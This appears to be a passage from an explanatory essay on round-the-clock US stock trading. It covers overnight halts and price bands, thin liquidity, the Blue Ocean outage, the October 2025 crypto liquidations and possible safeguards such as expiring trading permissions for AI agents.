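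The lack of a market-wide halt overnight is harder to fix. Griffiths notes that nobody calculated the S&P 500 overnight, and most of its stocks barely traded. A fund that tracks the index could replace it as the trigger, but a few large orders might then move the fund far enough to stop the whole market. About two-thirds of respondents to MEMX's poll, who came from just over 20 firms, wanted some version of the halt outside regular hours.

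Longer hours could also shorten the most serious halt. A 20% fall ends trading for the rest of the trading day, which until now meant until 4 a.m. But the new trading day starts at 9 p.m., and Griffiths warned that trading would resume then unless exchanges changed the rule. After a crash at 2 p.m., people would have seven hours to respond instead of 14. More than half of those polled wanted trading to wait for the next morning's opening auction.

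### Who can stop a share at 3 a.m.

The exchange that lists a share has "the authority, but not the obligation" to halt it overnight if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the band. A halted share stays halted until the night session ends, because the exchanges doubt that enough people would take part in a reopening auction.

The daytime five-minute pause starts automatically but gives people little time to intervene. An overnight halt at 9:30 p.m. gives them six and a half hours, but only if someone at the exchange decides to call it. That person has to judge whether a falling price reflects foreign news, a shortage of buyers or a faulty program. A mistaken halt could also prevent people who need to sell from doing so until 4 a.m.

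The SEC order does not specify how many staff must be on duty or how quickly they must decide. Griffiths suggested that exchanges might need to adapt their rules on erroneous trades to different staffing levels at night. The SEC received no public comments on the overnight protections before approving them in August. In July it had announced a roundtable for 17 September on preparations for 24-hour trading, how well systems would hold up, and the opportunities and difficulties of longer hours, according to Freewritings' *SEC announces roundtable on preparations for 24 hour trading* (2026). By the day of the roundtable, the SEC had approved both Nasdaq's new hours and the bands.

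As in the nickel crisis, permission to intervene at 3 a.m. does little good unless somebody is awake, knows what is happening and has the authority to act. If an exchange meets each of these three conditions on nine nights out of ten, independently of the others, it meets all three on only about 73% of nights.

### Trading with few people around

Trading costs more at night, but estimates of the difference depend on which shares are measured. Eaton and colleagues found that spreads in 174 regularly traded securities averaged 0.076% of the price overnight, compared with 0.034% in regular hours. At those spreads, buying and immediately reselling $10,000 of shares would cost about $7.60 overnight and $3.40 in regular hours. For less regularly traded securities, the overnight cost was about $36. An industry discussion summarised by SIFMA (2026), the trade association for US brokers and banks,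 put overnight spreads in less active shares at 10 to 20 times their daytime width.

Only two professional firms, Jane Street and Virtu, made markets on Blue Ocean in early 2024. Private investors supplied roughly half of the waiting orders, and many of those orders were badly priced. In the regularly traded securities, whoever had supplied the waiting order was down about 0.19% on average five minutes after a trade, because the price had moved against them.

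This is a particular problem for people who are asleep. The new sessions accept only limit orders, as Randall reports, so a customer who leaves an order to buy at $95 overnight may find that it traded just after bad news made the share worth $90. An AI agent that read the news could cancel the order in time. Either such an agent or a closed market would protect that customer.

But very little money can move the price of most stocks at night. Griffiths found that the median stock that traded overnight in April and May 2025 had only $8,465 of trading in the whole session. Five average agent accounts at Robinhood, each holding about $1,700, could match that by putting their full balances into the same trade. An agent that takes 240 seconds per decision can make 105 decisions between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., while its owner is in bed.

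But many of the people trading at that hour are awake. Around 80% of Blue Ocean's volume came through retail brokers in Asia and the Pacific, where it was daytime, so Eaton and colleagues doubted that tiredness had much effect on their results. An owner in Korea may supervise her agent better when it is night in New York.

### When Blue Ocean stopped

On 5 August 2024, as share prices fell around the world, Blue Ocean's system failed under the volume of orders. The platform stopped trading and cancelled trades that customers thought they had completed. South Korea's financial regulator said this affected about 90,000 accounts and 630 billion won of trades, or roughly $460 million.

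It was Monday afternoon in Seoul, so the customers were awake. They had followed the news and were entitled to sell, but the market where they were supposed to be able to do so wasn't working. Those whose sales Blue Ocean cancelled were arguably worse off than if the market had been closed, because they had made other plans believing they had sold.

Korean brokers cut off access to overnight trading. According to SIFMA, overnight volume fell from 26.5 million shares a day to 10 million, though the dollar value of trading rose to $500 million a day. The average share traded was therefore worth less than $19 before the cutoff and about $50 after it, so Korean customers had probably favoured low-priced shares. Other customers had brought volume back to 25 million shares a day by early 2025, and the Korean brokers restored access that November.

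With five exchange groups now open at night, a failure at one should do less damage. But they all depend on the same clearing house and the same systems to combine their prices into a public feed. A fault in either could affect every exchange at once, when far fewer engineers are working than at noon.

### The crypto market on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade at all hours, every day, and no rule halts them across all exchanges. On Friday 10 October 2025, after regular trading in US shares had ended, President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 that morning to below $105,000 that evening, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value. Over 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million accounts, the largest total on record.

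These closures, called liquidations, were automatic. Suppose a trader puts down $10,000 and borrows enough to hold $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up her deposit, so the exchange sells her position shortly before that. Each forced sale pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next liquidation, much as the stop-losses did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

When forced sales couldn't find buyers at acceptable prices, some exchanges used auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions to cover the losses of those who can't pay. A trader who owns $50,000 of a coin, for example, might protect herself by betting that its price will fall. If the exchange closes that bet halfway through a crash, without asking her and through no fault of hers, she keeps the profit so far but loses her protection for the rest of the crash.

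Automatic rules can also act on bad prices. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, a token designed to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so its rules liquidated some of their positions. Staff intervened only afterward, paying about $283 million in compensation.

Most of the damage happened around 5 p.m. in New York, when American traders were awake. They had the news and could trade, but many had borrowed so much that their positions closed within minutes.

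US shares had fallen 2.7% before the tariff announcement and stopped trading that evening. Trump softened his tone on Sunday, and the S&P 500 rose about 1.6% on Monday. By then bitcoin had recovered to around $115,000. If the trader with $100,000 of bitcoin had bought at $122,000 and the market had closed until Monday, she would have lost about $5,700 and kept $4,300 of her deposit. Because the market stayed open, she lost nearly all of it. But if the market had closed and the news had got worse, she would have owed more than she had, which is why the borrowers in the model by Chen and colleagues fear a closure.

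This comparison favours the share market partly because its investors borrow far less. With the same debts, closing the crypto market for the weekend might only have delayed its liquidations until Monday morning.

### A Saturday in December

The weekend when US exchanges extended their hours was another possible test. On Saturday 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and bitcoin fell sharply. Bitcoin holders could sell at once, while share investors had at least 21 hours before the exchanges opened on Sunday night to read the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat to the public.

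However, bitcoin and the S&P 500 make a poor comparison because bitcoin depends directly on cryptography, while most companies could replace theirs and keep operating. Bitcoin would probably have fallen further even if both markets had been open.

US bitcoin funds would be a better comparison, because they hold the same asset but their shares couldn't trade on the exchanges until Sunday night. Researchers could check whether people who owned bitcoin directly sold at Saturday's lowest prices, and whether fund investors sold less after they had time to think. The two groups would still differ, since people comfortable with constant trading may choose to own the coins. The funds' first prices are also harder to interpret because they came in an entirely new session.

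### Gains and losses

Round-the-clock trading lets traders act on news at night and, for the first time, see a public feed of the best prices on offer. They also pay wider spreads and have more hours to watch. Large firms can hire people for those hours, but a private customer can't. She has to either switch off her agent before bed, so that it can't react to bad news, or leave it running unsupervised. The choice was simpler when the market closed every night, because her agent could do little harm and other people's agents couldn't do much either.

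Under round-the-clock trading, exchange staff have a common set of price bands across every platform open at night and can halt trading in a share for hours, but they lose most of the time they used to have for repairs. They also have to cover more shifts. If each employee works 40 hours a week, keeping one person on duty took two employees under the old timetable and takes almost three under the new one, not counting cover for holidays or illness.

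Round-the-clock trading gives authorities an overnight price that shows how investors are reacting to news, but it leaves them less time on weeknights to act before trading resumes. If a bank got into trouble at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, officials used to have eight hours before its shares could trade on an exchange, and now they have one. The lost time matters less than those hours suggest because private platforms and index futures already traded at night, but it will matter more if overnight volume grows. The weekend is still long enough for the kind of rescue officials arranged in 2023, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management told investors that a move to seven-day trading "would not be surprising", according to Randall.

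### What could replace a closure

The simplest substitute is staff in another time zone. In winter, the US night session runs from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Singapore, so an office there could cover it during a normal working day. Participants in SIFMA's discussion stressed global support and clear procedures for escalating problems. But an overseas office needs the authority to halt trading in a share without consulting anyone in New York. The London Metal Exchange's Hong Kong team lacked comparable authority. The office also needs to know enough about US companies to use that authority sensibly.

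Exchanges could hold scheduled auctions overnight instead of trading continuously. Eaton and colleagues mention a precedent from around 2000, a midnight session in which institutions traded in batches. Buyers and sellers of a thinly traded share may never meet if they are spread over seven hours, while an auction at midnight would bring them together at one price. People would also know when they need to be awake, but someone with urgent news at 12:05 a.m. would have to wait for the next auction. Exchanges could leave the busiest shares trading continuously, because about 90% of overnight volume is in roughly 100 securities.

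The new one-hour evening break could help oversight more than its length suggests, because it comes at a known time and doesn't depend on a crash. A person supervising 20 agents has three minutes to check each one, compared with 15 seconds in a five-minute pause, and could catch an agent that has been losing money slowly all day. But technical staff need the same hour for other work, and a fault that starts at 9:05 p.m. could run for almost 23 hours before the next break.

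Automatic limits can cover those hours if they stop an agent from trading without forcing it to sell. An ordinary stop-loss order becomes a market order when the price reaches its trigger, and the night session doesn't accept market orders. Owners who rely on stop-losses may have no protection at night, though the ban on market orders also makes a chain of forced sales less likely. A sensitive order freeze like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation would probably stop agents too often in thin trading, when a single order can move the price.

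Brokers could also give each agent its own closing time. An agent's permission to trade would expire at 8 p.m. unless its owner renewed it, and a renewal for the night could come with a smaller spending limit. The market would stay open, but an agent whose owner forgot about it would not trade overnight. Owners might soon renew without looking, just as Citigroup's trader clicked through the warnings, so the smaller limit would probably protect them more than the renewal prompt.
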